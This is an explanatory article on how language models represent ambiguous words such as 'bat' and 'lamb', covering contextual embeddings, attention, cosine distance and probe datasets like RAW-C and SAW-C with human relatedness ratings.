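# Ambiguous words as a test of context-dependent meaning in language models

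## Ambiguous words and the vectors language models give them

An ambiguous word has more than one meaning, a property linguists call lexical ambiguity. The English word "bat" can mean a flying mammal or the club that a baseball player swings, and readers use nearby words such as "furry" or "wooden" to tell which is meant. A language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, turns each word of a text into a vector (an ordered list of numbers) and then revises that vector step by step using information from other words. Because "bat" is spelled the same in both meanings, researchers can compare the vectors that a model computes for it in two sentences and measure how far apart the surrounding words have moved them.

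### Homonymy and polysemy

In homonymy, unrelated meanings share a form, as in "bat", "bark" (the tree's and the dog's) and "match" (the stick that lights a fire and the sporting contest). The psychologist Jennifer Rodd attributes the shared form to historical accident in her encyclopedia entry *Word Meaning* (2026). In polysemy, the meanings are related. In Rodd's example, an athlete, a river, wet paint and a computer program can all "run", and the four uses overlap without being identical.

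The survey *Polysemy* (Haber and Poesio, 2024) describes two common ways in which a word gains a new meaning from an existing one. One is metaphor, as when the mouth of a river is named after the mouth of a face. The other is metonymy, where a word comes to cover another aspect of the same thing, so that "school" can mean a building, its administration or its sports team. Some extensions follow a pattern, as with "chicken" and "lamb", which each name both an animal and its meat. The survey cites work that found 27 such patterns from English across 14 languages.

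A sense is one of a word's distinct meanings, whether or not it is related to the others. Haber and Poesio use the term only for related meanings. Strictly speaking, homonymy and polysemy are relations between two senses rather than properties of a word. "Bank" the company and "bank" the side of a river are homonymous, while "bank" the company and "bank" the building it occupies are polysemous.

These definitions are easier to state than to apply. Lexicographers mainly test whether two meanings share an etymology and whether people see them as related. Under the first test, meanings that descend from the same older word are polysemous, and meanings that come from different words are homonymous. The two tests often agree. *Toward an Integrative Approach for Making Sense Distinctions* points out that the "school" in "school of fish" comes from Middle Dutch, while the one in "high school" comes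 from Greek by way of Latin, and the two meanings have no obvious connection. The tests disagree about the "murder" in "murder of crows", which grew out of the word for the crime. Etymology makes the two meanings polysemous, but the same paper classifies them as homonymous because they are now so far apart.

The relatedness test is vague, its results vary with the judge and the context, and it is open to folk etymology, the false histories that people make up for words. The etymology test depends on a historical record that is often unclear and on an arbitrary choice of how far back to go. Rodd, Gaskell and Marslen-Wilson (2000), in *The Advantages and Disadvantages of Semantic Ambiguity*, suggested that the two types may be the ends of a continuum, but still found that they affect word recognition differently. In their experiments, volunteers decided as fast as they could whether an item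 was an English word. They responded faster to words with many related senses than to words with few. They responded more slowly to words with several unrelated meanings, though that slowdown was statistically reliable only when they heard the words instead of reading them.

Researchers can use dictionaries to label a word's meanings as related or unrelated, since dictionaries put related meanings under one entry and unrelated meanings under separate entries. For *RAW-C*, a collection of ambiguous words in short sentences, Trott and Bergen (2021) looked up 115 words in both Merriam-Webster and the Oxford English Dictionary. Both dictionaries separate the two kinds of "bat" and keep "lamb" the animal together with "lamb" the meat. They disagreed about only one word, "drill" (an electric drill, a grueling drill). That is high agreement, but the words came from earlier experiments on homonymy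 and polysemy, which had probably avoided many of the unclear cases. For three more words, neither dictionary separated the two uses. A "best-selling novel" is a work and a "thick novel" is an object, but it is hard to say whether "novel" is ambiguous there or whether the adjectives only bring out different aspects of one meaning.

Estimates of how much of English is ambiguous vary widely. Trott and Bergen put homonymy at about 7% of word forms and polysemy at as many as 84%, citing a 2004 paper by Rodd, Gaskell and Marslen-Wilson. The two groups can overlap, because a homonym's unrelated meanings can each have several related senses. Haber and Poesio quote lower estimates, 4% of English words for homonymy and 40% of frequent English words for polysemy, but also cite scholars who think that practically every content word is polysemous. Trott and Bergen cite Haber and Poesio's source for the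 4% figure too, but as an average across languages. The polysemy estimates probably differ largely because studies divide a word's uses more or less finely. In all these estimates, homonyms like "bat" are a small minority, and polysemous words like "lamb" are far more typical of the vocabulary a model has to handle.

### From a token to a vector in context

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, and a rarer word may take two or three. For each token in the vocabulary, the model stores one vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers learned during training. This vector is the token's static embedding.

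Older systems such as word2vec and GloVe gave each word only one vector. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation in Transformer* (Marques, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) explains that such a vector has to merge all of a word's senses, with the frequent senses counting for more. The static embedding of "bat" therefore reflects both the animal and the baseball sense. *Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) describes the meanings in static embeddings as "entangled".

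If each word in "He saw a furry bat" is one token, the model begins by looking up five static embeddings. The lookup for "bat" uses only the token's number in the vocabulary, so it returns the same vector in "He saw a wooden bat", in a zoology textbook and in a sports report.

The same word can start out with different vectors for two reasons. Some models, including BERT and GPT-2, add a second vector that encodes the token's position in the text, so "bat" as the fifth token starts out slightly different from "bat" as the ninth. Some tokenizers also use one token for a word at the start of a text and another for the same word in the middle. These two sentences avoid both problems because they put the word in the same place.

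After the lookup, the transformer makes all further changes to the vector. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) call the transformer the standard architecture for large language models in *Transformers*, a chapter of their textbook. A transformer is a stack of layers, 12 in the small GPT-2 model and 64 in the much larger Qwen2.5-32B. Each layer takes in one vector per token and produces a revised vector for each. The vector a layer produces for "bat" is the word's contextualized representation at that layer, so a 12-layer model produces twelve of them for one occurrence of the word.

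Information passes from one token to another only through a step called attention. In each layer several attention heads run side by side, and each head has three learned matrices that turn every token's vector into a query, a key and a value. To update "bat", a head takes the dot product of the query for "bat" with the key of each token in the sentence, which gives every token a score. It converts the scores into weights that are positive and add up to 1. Then it sums the values in proportion to their weights, and the layer adds the result to the vector that "bat" already had. For a single head, leaving out some rescaling:

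new bat = old bat + w₁ · value(He) + w₂ · value(saw) + w₃ · value(a) + w₄ · value(furry) + w₅ · value(bat)

The context cue is the word that settles the meaning, here "furry". If its weight w₄ is large, the vector for "bat" shifts in the direction of the value for "furry". If "wooden" replaces "furry", the vector shifts in a different direction.

Rivière and Trott found a weight that large in the smallest model of Pythia, a family of openly available language models. One head gave the cue an average weight of 0.76 when it updated the ambiguous noun. But the cue always comes right before the noun in their sentences, so the head may give some of that weight to any token in that position.

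After attention, a small neural network transforms each token's vector separately, which completes the layer. The next layer repeats the procedure on the revised vectors with its own matrices. The vector for "furry" now contains some information from "saw" and "a", which the vector for "bat" can receive indirectly. A model like GPT-2 uses the final vector for "bat" to calculate which token is likely to come next. The last layer therefore does more than represent what "bat" means, which is one reason to look at the intermediate layers as well.

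### Encoders and decoders

The tokens that can contribute to the vector for "bat" depend on the kind of model. In an encoder, such as Google's BERT, every token can attend to every other token. In a decoder, a token can attend only to itself and to the tokens before it. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, describes both patterns. The difference follows from the training task. Developers train an encoder by hiding a word and having the model predict it from the words on both sides. They train a decoder to predict the next word from the previous ones, which would be pointless if the next word were already part of the calculation. GPT, Claude and Llama are all decoders, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026) note in *Large Language Models*.

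A decoder's vector for an ambiguous word cannot reflect the words that come after it. In "The bat flew out of the cave" and "The bat cracked on the first pitch", an encoder can use "cave" and "pitch" to change its vector for "bat". A decoder's vectors for "bat" are identical at every layer, because the two sentences are the same up to and including that word. The model may still get the meaning right, since its vectors for "cave" and the other later words can draw on everything before them, but the vector for "bat" would not show this.

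Rivière and Trott ran into this problem with verbs. In their sentences, a modifier before an ambiguous noun clarifies its meaning ("marinated lamb"), but the words that clarify an ambiguous verb come after it ("broke the promise"). Pythia models are decoders, so their vector for a word can't reflect the words after it. Rivière and Trott therefore dropped the pairs with ambiguous verbs and kept 504 of the 672 sentence pairs.

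Encoders and decoders usually differ in other ways too, such as size and training data, so a gap between BERT and Llama could come from any of these differences. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) allows a cleaner comparison because it trains encoders and decoders in pairs, on the same data and with the same architecture and training recipe.

### Cosine distance

To say how far apart two vectors for "bat" are, most of the researchers in this area use cosine distance. For two vectors a and b it is

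distance(a, b) = 1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

where a · b is the dot product (multiply the matching entries and add up the results) and ‖a‖ is the length of a. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the vectors. The distance is therefore 0 when they point in the same direction, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they point in opposite directions. How long the vectors are makes no difference.

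Suppose a toy model has vectors with only two entries, the first larger for animals and the second larger for sports equipment. (The entries of real vectors rarely have such clear interpretations.) The static embedding of "bat" is (1, 1), halfway between the two. After the model's layers process the sentence, the vector is (3, 1) in "He saw a furry bat" and (1, 3) in "He saw a wooden bat". The dot product of these vectors is 3 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 6, and each has length √(3² + 1²) = √10, so their cosine is 6/10 and their cosine distance is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Before the layers processed them, the distance was 0 because both sentences started from (1, 1). If "He saw a fruit bat" produces (4, 2), its distance from the "furry" vector is only about 0.01, as we would hope, since both sentences are about the animal.

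Distances in real models can be much smaller than 0.4, partly because the vectors in many models point in roughly similar directions. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) measured these distances in the small GPT-2 model, using 167 pairs of sentences with homonyms. The average distance between the two vectors for the same word was 0.069 in the early layers, 0.215 in the middle layers and 0.167 in the late layers, so the vectors moved apart and then came partway back together.

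Some of that distance probably has little to do with meaning. One example pair contrasts "The bank of the river was muddy" with "I need to go to the bank to deposit money". GPT-2 is a decoder, so its vector for a word depends only on that word and the words before it. In both sentences, the words that settle the meaning of "bank" come after it. In the first, only "The" comes before "bank", so "river" cannot have affected the vector.

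## Ambiguity as a measuring instrument and as a thing to explain

Psychologists and linguists studied ambiguous words long before language models existed. They wanted to know how people learn and store the meanings of a word like "bat", and how readers settle on one meaning quickly enough to keep up with the text. Many of them now use language models in that work. Researchers who study the models themselves, by contrast, take it for granted that "bat" has two meanings and use that fact to find out what a model does with the surrounding words.

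Research that uses ambiguity to test models and research that tries to explain ambiguity share words, sentences and sometimes whole datasets, so readers can easily mistake a result in one for a result in the other. The two differ most in what a mismatch between a model and people means.

### A model as a stand-in for a reader

*Shades of meaning* (Cevoli, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) is a good example of the older project. Its simulations start from a psychological theory of Rodd's in which each meaning is a point in a space with many dimensions. An unambiguous word such as "frog" leads to one point, a homonym such as "bark" to points far apart, and a polysemous word such as "shade" to points close together. A reader who meets "bark" begins with a blend of its meanings and has to settle on one, which takes longer when the meanings are unrelated. The theory fits what psychologists know about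 reading speed, but it does not explain where this layout comes from, and earlier simulations of the theory had built the layout in.

Cevoli and colleagues suspected that people could learn the layout of word meanings from the way words occur in text. BERT suited the question because it learns only from text. The researchers took 641 words that earlier studies of word recognition had classified (259 homonymous, 140 polysemous, 242 unambiguous). They collected about 2.6 million passages containing these words, each roughly 100 words long, from the British National Corpus. For each word, they averaged the cosine distances between all pairs of its vectors in BERT's last layer. Ambiguous words had more spread-out vectors than unambiguous words.

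Cevoli and colleagues point out that spread alone does not show that distant vectors have different meanings, so they examined "bark" and "shade" more closely, with 500 passages each. They labelled the meanings using Italian translations from Google Translate, because Italian has different words for a dog's bark and a tree's. Vectors for the same meaning of "bark" had an average cosine similarity of 0.57, against 0.49 for different meanings. For "shade" the gap was smaller, 0.55 against 0.51. They then trained a simple classifier to identify the meanings from half of the vectors and tested it on the other half. It was right 94% of the time for "bark", which had two labels, and 74% for "shade", which had fourteen.

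This counts as a success because it supports a claim about people, regardless of how good BERT is as a language model. If BERT can learn the layout from text, psychologists do not have to assume that people need a more elaborate way of learning it, though people may still learn it in some other way.

If a result in this project doesn't fit the theory, the problem is with the theory or the materials. The theory puts related senses close together, yet the polysemous words seemed to be even more spread out than the homonyms. Cevoli and colleagues drew no strong conclusion from this. They noted that polysemous words vary a great deal in how related their senses are, and that the dictionary classifications behind the word lists are partly subjective. Haber and Poesio write in their survey that, in all such work, researchers can learn about people from a language model if the model reproduces how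 people process and represent words.

### A word as a test of a model

An ambiguity probe is a set of ambiguous words in controlled contexts that researchers use to measure a model. People rate how related a word's meanings are in two sentences, and their average ratings, called relatedness norms, serve as the standard. Researchers then check how well the distances between the model's vectors match these norms. Rivière, Beatty-Martínez and Trott (2024) explain in *Evaluating Contextualized Representations of (Spanish) Ambiguous Words* that ambiguous words are useful because they let researchers separate a word's form from its representations in context.

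When ambiguity is the thing to explain, a poor fit to human judgments counts against the model. *RAW-C*, a collection of ambiguous words in short sentences, includes human ratings of how related the uses of each word are, and BERT's distances explain only part of the variation in those ratings. *Contextualized Sensorimotor Norms* (2022) added human ratings of how strongly each use of the same words involves the senses and bodily action. People judged uses that differed more on these sensorimotor ratings to be less related. The sensorimotor ratings also improved the prediction of relatedness beyond what BERT's distances and the dictionary classifications achieved together.

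This result can be interpreted in two ways, and both may be right. Someone evaluating BERT can take it to mean that vectors learned from text lack something people know about lambs and bats. A psychologist can take it as evidence that people's word meanings include sensory experience, and that a theory that derives them from text alone is incomplete.

### One dataset in both projects

Using the same mismatch for both purposes causes problems. Researchers first used the *RAW-C* ratings to evaluate language models. Trott and Bergen then used the ratings to test theories of how people represent meaning, with language models as a tool (*Word Meaning Is Both Categorical and Continuous*, 2023).

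Suppose people rate the two bats in "furry bat" and "wooden bat" as much less related than BERT's distance between them would suggest. If we trust the distance as a measure of how far apart the two uses are, the mismatch shows that people add a boundary between senses that is absent from the distance. If we trust the ratings, it shows that BERT separates the senses too weakly. Each conclusion depends on trusting the measurement that the other puts in doubt. Both could be true, but the mismatch cannot establish both, so citing one in support of the other is circular.

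Evidence from a third source avoids this problem. Cevoli and colleagues faced a smaller version of it because Google Translate, which supplied their labels, might use technology similar to BERT. The labels could then agree with BERT's vectors for reasons unrelated to how people understand "bark". They therefore repeated the test with labels on which at least two of three human raters agreed. The classifier's accuracy rose to 98% for "bark" and 84% for "shade".

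### Word sense disambiguation is a third thing

Engineers use ambiguous words in a task called word sense disambiguation. A program gets a sentence containing one of these words and a list of the word's senses, and has to choose the sense that fits. This can help a translation system pick the right word, for instance. The score is the share of correct choices.

That score depends on the list of senses. Cevoli and colleagues mention three dictionaries that give 7, 24 and 35 meanings for the verb "make", and a program that does well with 7 options may do badly with 35. The usual lists also don't record how far apart the senses are. Haber and Poesio point out that "bank" meaning a building should be closer to "bank" meaning an institution than to "bank" meaning a riverside, but in a flat list all three are simply different.

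The task also leaves out variation within a sense. In an example from Trott and Bergen, a reader may find "runs" in "the cheetah runs" closer in meaning to "runs" in "the jaguar runs" than in "the toddler runs", although a dictionary could put all three under one sense. A program that assigns that sense to all three would get full marks.

A system can also reach high accuracy without using much context. Haber and Poesio cite a study in which BERT-based systems scored above 94 out of 100 on examples of each word's most frequent sense. A program could get these examples right by always guessing that sense. Guessing this way would not help on an ambiguity probe, because it does not increase the distance between two vectors for "bat".

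### The argument for the probe

The argument for using ambiguous words to measure language models depends on four premises. The target word is the ambiguous word whose vector the researchers examine.

1. The target word has the same form in every sentence, so the model starts from the same vector each time.
2. The sentences differ only in the context cue, so any difference between the word's later vectors comes from the context.
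3. If these differences follow the sense and not just the wording, the vectors represent a meaning that depends on context.
4. Human ratings provide one standard for comparing all models.

Each of them is open to objection, and the third is in the most trouble.

Using the same word in both sentences ensures that a test measures sensitivity to context. Most of the Stanford Contextual Word Similarity dataset doesn't do this. It has 2,003 pairs of words in sentences, with human ratings of how similar the words are, and only about 12% of the pairs contain the same word twice. Most are pairs like "left" and "abandon", which are similar in any context, so an old system such as word2vec can do well on them with its fixed vectors, as Trott and Bergen note. When both sentences contain "bat", the fixed vectors are identical, and a model can only distinguish the two uses by their context.

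One objection is that a tokenizer may split a rare word into several tokens, leaving no single vector to start from. Rivière and colleagues handle this by averaging the tokens' vectors. If the tokenizer splits the word the same way in both sentences, the averages also start out equal.

Position is harder to control. Haber and Poesio cite a study which found that a word's position in its sentence changes its BERT vector enough to disturb the similarities between senses. Sentences from real texts differ in length and put the target word in different places, which is why Rivière and colleagues wrote their own. Even then, if the tokenizer splits a cue in two, the target word moves one position later. Researchers can require an exact match, but this leaves fewer sentence pairs. For one of their experiments, Scott and colleagues required the same tokenization and position in both sentences, and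 clearly different model predictions for the two. Of 190 candidate pairs of homonym sentences, they kept between 66 and 86, depending on the model.

When a word's vector differs between two sentences, the difference almost certainly comes from the context, because the model starts from the same vector and applies the same layers in both. But this doesn't show that the word's meaning changed, since any change of wording moves a vector at least slightly. Haber and Poesio report that in BERT the vectors of stop words, meaning very common words such as "the" and "of", can vary as much as those of polysemous words, even though "the" has fewer senses than "run". To control for the effect of wording, Scott and colleagues compared their homonyms with words like "cat" in reordered sentences, where the wording changes but the sense stays the same.

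A distance between "furry bat" and "wooden bat" therefore means nothing until there is something to compare it with. *RAW-C* supplies a comparison by giving each word four sentences, two for each sense:

- He saw a fruit bat.
- He saw a furry bat.
- He saw a wooden bat.
- He saw a baseball bat.

Any two of the four sentences form a minimal pair, differing only in the one-word cue. In a same-sense pair, such as "fruit" and "furry", both cues point to the same sense of "bat". In a different-sense pair, such as "furry" and "wooden", they point to different senses. This gives two same-sense pairs and four different-sense pairs. If the vectors for "bat" are further apart in the different-sense pairs, the word change alone cannot be the reason, because both kinds of pair change one word.

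But context cues for the same sense may resemble each other more than cues for different senses. The vectors could then vary with the sense even if the model has not resolved the ambiguity.

### Three imagined models

Three simple, made-up models show what the four sentences can detect. As in the earlier toy example, each entry of a vector has a clear interpretation, but the vectors now have three entries, for animals, plants and sport. The static embedding of "bat" is (1, 0, 1), because the word occurs in texts about animals and texts about sport.

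The fixed-vector model takes no account of context. It gives (1, 0, 1) for "bat" every time.

The averaging model adds the cue's vector to the vector for "bat" and divides by two. We leave out the words "He saw a" because they are the same in all four sentences. The vector for "furry" is (2, 0, 0), which is all animal, and the vector for "baseball" is (0, 0, 2), which is all sport. "Fruit" and "wooden" are both (0, 2, 0) because fruit and wood both come from plants. Dividing by two does not affect cosine distance, so we can use the sums, which are (3, 0, 1) for "furry bat", (1, 0, 3) for "baseball bat", and (1, 2, 1) for both "fruit bat" and "wooden bat".

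The sense-lookup model has two entries for "bat", (1, 0, 0) for the animal and (0, 0, 1) for the club. It uses the cue to choose one and returns that entry unchanged.

| Pair of cues | Sense | Fixed-vector | Averaging | Sense-lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fruit, furry | same | 0 | 0.48 | 0 |
| wooden, baseball | same | 0 | 0.48 | 0 |
| furry, wooden | different | 0 | 0.48 | 1 |
| fruit, wooden | different | 0 | 0 | 1 |
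| furry, baseball | different | 0 | 0.40 | 1 |
| fruit, baseball | different | 0 | 0.48 | 1 |

The fixed-vector model fails immediately. The averaging model also fails, because its vectors for same-sense pairs are 0.48 apart, while those for different-sense pairs are only 0.34 apart on average. It even gives "fruit bat" and "wooden bat" the same vector. A researcher who tested only "furry bat" and "wooden bat" would miss this problem, because their vectors are 0.48 apart.

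That result depends on the choice of cues, however. If we replace "fruit" with "hairy" and "wooden" with "softball", and assume that their vectors are the same as those of "furry" and "baseball", the averaging model has a distance of 0 for both same-sense pairs and 0.40 for all four different-sense pairs. These distances separate the senses only because they reflect the similarity of the neighboring words.

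Real models are closer to the averaging model than one might hope, since an attention head also computes a weighted sum of vectors. In a transformer, however, the weights depend on the target word, and further layers transform the result. These differences allow it to do more than average, but only experiments can show whether it does.

The sense-lookup model separates same-sense from different-sense pairs perfectly, and it does use context, since it needs the cue to choose an entry. But it represents "bat" identically in "fruit bat" and "furry bat", and it could place two related senses as far apart as two unrelated ones. To distinguish it from a model that captures shades of meaning, researchers need graded ratings as well as same-or-different labels.

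### A word with only one sense as a control

The averaging model can slip past the same-sense pairs when the cues resemble each other, but not past a word that has only one relevant sense. "He saw a furry toy" and "He saw a wooden toy" contain the same two cues as the "bat" sentences, and "toy" means a plaything in both. Write x for the static embedding of the target word, f for "furry" and w for "wooden". The distance the target word moves in the averaging model is the length of

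(x + f)/2 − (x + w)/2 = (f − w)/2

and x has dropped out. The model moves "toy" exactly as far as "bat", and in the same direction. If the cue really selects a sense of "bat", we would expect "bat" to move further than "toy" does. One complication is that cosine distance, unlike the shift itself, does depend on x. Researchers who run this control should either compare the shifts or choose control words whose starting vectors have a similar length and direction to that of the ambiguous word.

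Rivière and Trott raise a related question, whether the attention heads that use the cue in "marinated lamb" do the same for an unambiguous noun, as in "marinated pork". They left this for later research. If the heads do, they combine nouns with their modifiers in general, and "disambiguation" is too narrow a name for what they do.

The probe would still be useful in that case. Rivière and Trott already treat disambiguation as a special case of the way models adapt words to their context, and a general mechanism may be enough for a researcher who only wants to know how much a model uses context. It would matter for the stronger claim that the model distinguishes the animal sense of a word from the meat sense.

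Cevoli and colleagues included 242 unambiguous words, but they took their passages from real texts instead of putting identical cues around both kinds of word. They think ambiguous words probably occur in more varied passages than unambiguous ones, so part of the extra spread could come from the varied wording. Only identical cues would rule this out.

### People as the standard

Researchers can't directly compare distances between models, because a distance of 0.1 may be large in one model and small in another. Anisotropy, the tendency of vectors to point in similar directions, can be extreme. Haber and Poesio cite an analysis of GPT-2 in which two random words had an almost perfect cosine similarity in the last layer. Researchers can instead use human ratings to check whether the pairs that are further apart in a given model are also the ones that people find less related. This works whatever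 the typical distance in that model is.

Human ratings may be a poor standard for judging how well a model handles meaning. Raters disagree with each other, and the *RAW-C* ratings come from 77 students at one university, most of them around 20 years old. Rating how related two uses of "bat" are is also a conscious judgment about language, which may differ from how people understand words when they read. A model might use context well and still fail to match such ratings.

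The usual reply is to treat people as a benchmark. Researchers measure how well one rater matches the average of the others and compare the model with that, so the model isn't expected to agree with people more than people agree with each other. Researchers also compare all models with the same ratings, so any quirks in the ratings apply to every model. I find this reply convincing for ranking models by how closely they resemble these raters, but less convincing for ranking them by how well they use context, because a quirk in the ratings can favor one kind of model over another.

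### Does the distance follow the sense or the context?

Two experiments test whether a model's vectors follow the sense of a word or only the words around it. Haber and Poesio (2020), in *Assessing Polyseme Sense Similarity through Co-predication Acceptability and Contextualised Embedding Distance*, compared BERT's vectors with two kinds of human judgment. In one, people rated how similar a word's meanings are in two sentences. In the other, they judged the acceptability of co-predication, where a single sentence uses two interpretations of a word at once. "The newspaper wasn't very interesting, so she folded it and put it away" sounds natural, although the first half is about the content and the second about the paper. "The match burned my fingers but ended without a winner" sounds like a joke. Linguists have long used this contrast to tell polysemy from homonymy.

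The materials covered ten polysemous nouns, each with two to four senses, and had two short sentences per sense. For "newspaper", examples were "The newspaper fired its editor in chief" (the organization) and "The newspaper got wet from the rain" (the object). Online workers rated how similar the senses were in pairs of sentences, and how acceptable the sentences were when joined into one, such as "The newspaper fired its editor in chief and was sued for defamation".

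The similarity of BERT's vectors for the noun correlated at 0.48 with the acceptability of the joined sentences. Its correlation with the rated similarity of the senses was only 0.21 and not statistically significant. Haber and Poesio concluded that BERT may encode contexts better than word meanings. On this view, its vectors reflect whether two contexts could plausibly occur together, which is more useful for predicting whether a joined sentence sounds natural than whether the word means the same thing in both contexts.

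This is the averaging model's weakness in a real system, but the evidence is not strong. The test used only ten words. Their sense similarity ratings all fell in the upper half of the scale, while acceptability ratings covered the whole scale, and a narrow range of ratings tends to lower a correlation. The sentences also differed in much more than one word, so the vectors had a lot of context to reflect. A later study by Haber, described in the Haber and Poesio survey, found a correlation of 0.69 between human similarity labels and a larger version of BERT. The vectors in that study clearly separated the unrelated meanings of homonyms, but those for the same and different senses of polysemous words largely overlapped. The probe may therefore be more reliable for homonyms such as "bat" than for polysemous words such as "newspaper".

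Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Context and POS in Action*, varied the sense of a word independently of the wording around it. They chose 64 Chinese homonyms and wrote eight pairs of sentences for each, 512 in all. The homonym had the same sense in half of the pairs and different senses in the other half, and the two sentences were either nearly identical in wording or quite different. For example, fěnsī can mean noodles or fans of a celebrity. In a pair with similar wording and different senses, artists complain about noodles that taste bad and about fans who are out of control. In a pair with different wording and the same sense, one sentence praises a mother's noodle soup and the other calls noodles a common ingredient of Cantonese cooking. The averaging model would do badly on both pairs.

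Half of the homonyms also had both a noun sense and a verb sense. Chinese verbs have no endings that mark them as verbs, so a reader has to work out the part of speech from the sentence.

Xie and colleagues had people and language models rate how similar the two senses were on a scale from 1 to 7. They prompted the models for ratings, so the main result concerns the models' answers, not their vectors. The 55 participants in the final analysis were right 86.9% of the time. The best model, Qwen3-8B-Base, reached 68.9%, and only a few models did better than chance. The comparison somewhat favors people, because the researchers had excluded participants with an accuracy below 70%, a cutoff the best model would have missed. The two best models were small, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, so their scores are weak evidence about the largest current models.

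When the sense was the same, similar wording led people to answer faster and models to give the correct answers more probability. When the sense was different, it had the opposite effects. This complicates using people as a standard, because if wording also sways their judgments of sense, a model that matches their ratings may partly be matching that influence.

When the wording was similar and the senses differed, people took longer to respond if the senses also belonged to different parts of speech, but Qwen3-8B-Base showed no such effect. Xie and colleagues infer that only people use part of speech to resolve homonyms, and suggest that this may be why the models did worse. The longer response times show that people are sensitive to part of speech, but are only indirect evidence that it helps them answer correctly.

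For the two best language models, Xie and colleagues also measured the angle between the homonym's vectors in the two sentences and added it to a statistical model of how long people took to answer. From layer 19 onward, the angle improved the prediction, even when the statistical model already included a measure of how unexpected or uncertain the language model's own answer was. The vectors therefore contained information about what people find difficult that was missing from the language models' answers.

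## Sentence pairs that change only the cue to meaning

Trott and Bergen wrote four short sentences for each of the 115 words in RAW-C, like the four about the "bat". They later dropped the three words whose uses neither dictionary separated. Of the remaining 112 words, 38 are homonyms and 74 are polysemes; 84 are nouns and 28 are verbs. Each word's four sentences form six pairs, for a total of 672 pairs.

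Usually only the cue changes, but for 13 of the words at least one sentence also needs "an" where the others have "a".

Trott and Bergen also kept the target word's part of speech and inflection the same in all four sentences. Other researchers are less strict. One list of test pairs from Scott and colleagues sets "She broke her arm playing soccer" against "They decided to arm the guards", and a brown "bear" against someone who "could not bear" a weight. The target word comes fourth in all of these sentences, which controls for position. But in each pair it is a noun in one sentence and a verb in the other, so a model could give the two uses different vectors because of grammar alone.

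### How people rated the pairs

Each of the 77 students rated one pair for each of the 115 original words, so nobody saw a word such as "bat" in more than one pair. They read the two sentences with the target word in bold and rated its two uses on a five-point scale from "totally unrelated" to "same meaning". Each pair received about 13 ratings. The survey also included two trick questions to catch students who weren't paying attention. One showed the same sentence twice, and the other paired the noun "rose" with the verb "rose".

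Trott and Bergen scored the answers from 0 to 4. (Rivière and Trott give the scale as 1 to 5, but adding one to every rating doesn't change any correlation.) The median score for same-sense pairs was 4 for both homonyms and polysemes. The median for different-sense pairs was 0 for homonyms and 2 for polysemes.

The polysemes also varied much more. Both of the following pairs count as polysemy, but people found "marinated lamb" and "baby lamb" closely related, and "hostile atmosphere" and "gaseous atmosphere" much less so.

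The same-sense and different-sense labels came from the dictionaries, not the raters. To see how well the ratings agree with these labels, Trott and Bergen trained a simple classifier to guess the dictionary label from a pair's average rating. It was right for 87% of pairs it had not seen. Always answering "different" would give 67%, since four of every six pairs are different-sense. For different-sense pairs, the classifier told homonyms from polysemes 79% of the time, against 66% for always answering "polyseme". The ratings therefore follow the dictionaries fairly well, though far from perfectly on whether a word is a homonym or a polyseme.

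The raters agreed quite closely. Trott and Bergen computed the rank correlation between each student's ratings and the average of everyone else's. A rank correlation is 1 when two people put the pairs in the same order and around 0 when their orders are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.79, and individual students ranged from 0.55 to 0.88.

Trott and Bergen also released sense dominance ratings for the different-sense pairs, which measure how strongly one sense outweighs the other. Researchers can use these to check whether a model favours a word's dominant sense even when the cue points to the other one.

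### The Spanish counterpart

Rivière and colleagues followed the same plan for Spanish in a set they call SAW-C. It has 102 nouns and 812 pairs. Two of the researchers, both native speakers from Puerto Rico, wrote the sentences, taking some nouns from published lists and thinking of others themselves. They checked the latter in the dictionary of the Real Academia Española. For "aceite" (oil), the sentences are:

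- Compró el aceite de oliva. (She bought the olive oil.)
- Compró el aceite de cocina. (She bought the cooking oil.)
- Compró el aceite de motor. (She bought the motor oil.)
- Compró el aceite de carro. (She bought the car oil.)

Most nouns have six pairs, as in English, but some have more, up to 28.

Spanish grammar makes it harder to change only one word. Eight of the 102 nouns have a different gender in each sense, so the article changes too. Some cues need a preposition and others don't, as in "un banco cómodo" (a comfortable bench) and "un banco de plástico" (a plastic bench). In 187 of the 812 pairs, the sentences differ in more than the cue word, nearly always by one extra word. These pairs are still far more closely matched than sentences taken from real texts, but a strict comparison should also be run without them to check that the results hold.

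Rivière and colleagues recruited 139 people online and kept the responses of 131, mostly from Mexico, Spain and Chile. Agreement among them, measured as in RAW-C, averaged 0.77. On a scale from 1 to 5, same-sense pairs averaged 4.35 and different-sense pairs 2.11. Converted to that scale, the RAW-C averages are 4.46 and 2.31, so the gap between the two kinds of pair was about the same for English and Spanish speakers.

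The writers spoke a different variety of Spanish from almost all the raters, so some sentences may have sounded odd. Still, the average ratings from Mexico, Spain and Chile correlated above 0.82 with each other.

### Small details that change the result

In "aceite de oliva", the cue comes after the noun, where a decoder cannot use it, so Rivière and colleagues could test only encoders.

Haber and Poesio (2021), in *Patterns of Lexical Ambiguity in Contextualised Language Models*, had the same problem with English nouns. Their sentences begin with the target word, so GPT-2 gave "newspaper" the same vector in every context, and they left the model out.

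Rivière and Trott had dropped the verb pairs in RAW-C for this reason, but they later included verbs by putting the cue first, as in "The glass was broken" and "The promise was broken". They also wrote versions of the noun sentences with filler words between the cue and the noun, as in "tense kind of atmosphere", to check whether a model relies on the cue or just on the previous word.

The people who rated SAW-C saw sentences without a final full stop, and Rivière and colleagues at first gave the models the same text. When they added the full stop, the models' distances matched the ratings better. RoBERTa models, a family of encoders derived from BERT, were especially sensitive to the added full stop. Larger models did better than smaller ones only when the sentences included it.

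A full stop doesn't help a reader work out which kind of oil someone bought. It most likely raised the scores because the models had mostly seen complete, punctuated sentences in training and handled unpunctuated ones less well. If so, a ranking of models on SAW-C partly reflects how well each model handles the format. Rivière and colleagues chose the full stop after seeing this effect. That is reasonable, but another team might have chosen the other format and concluded that model size doesn't matter.

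A decoder would not have this problem with the noun sentences in RAW-C, because the full stop comes after the target word.

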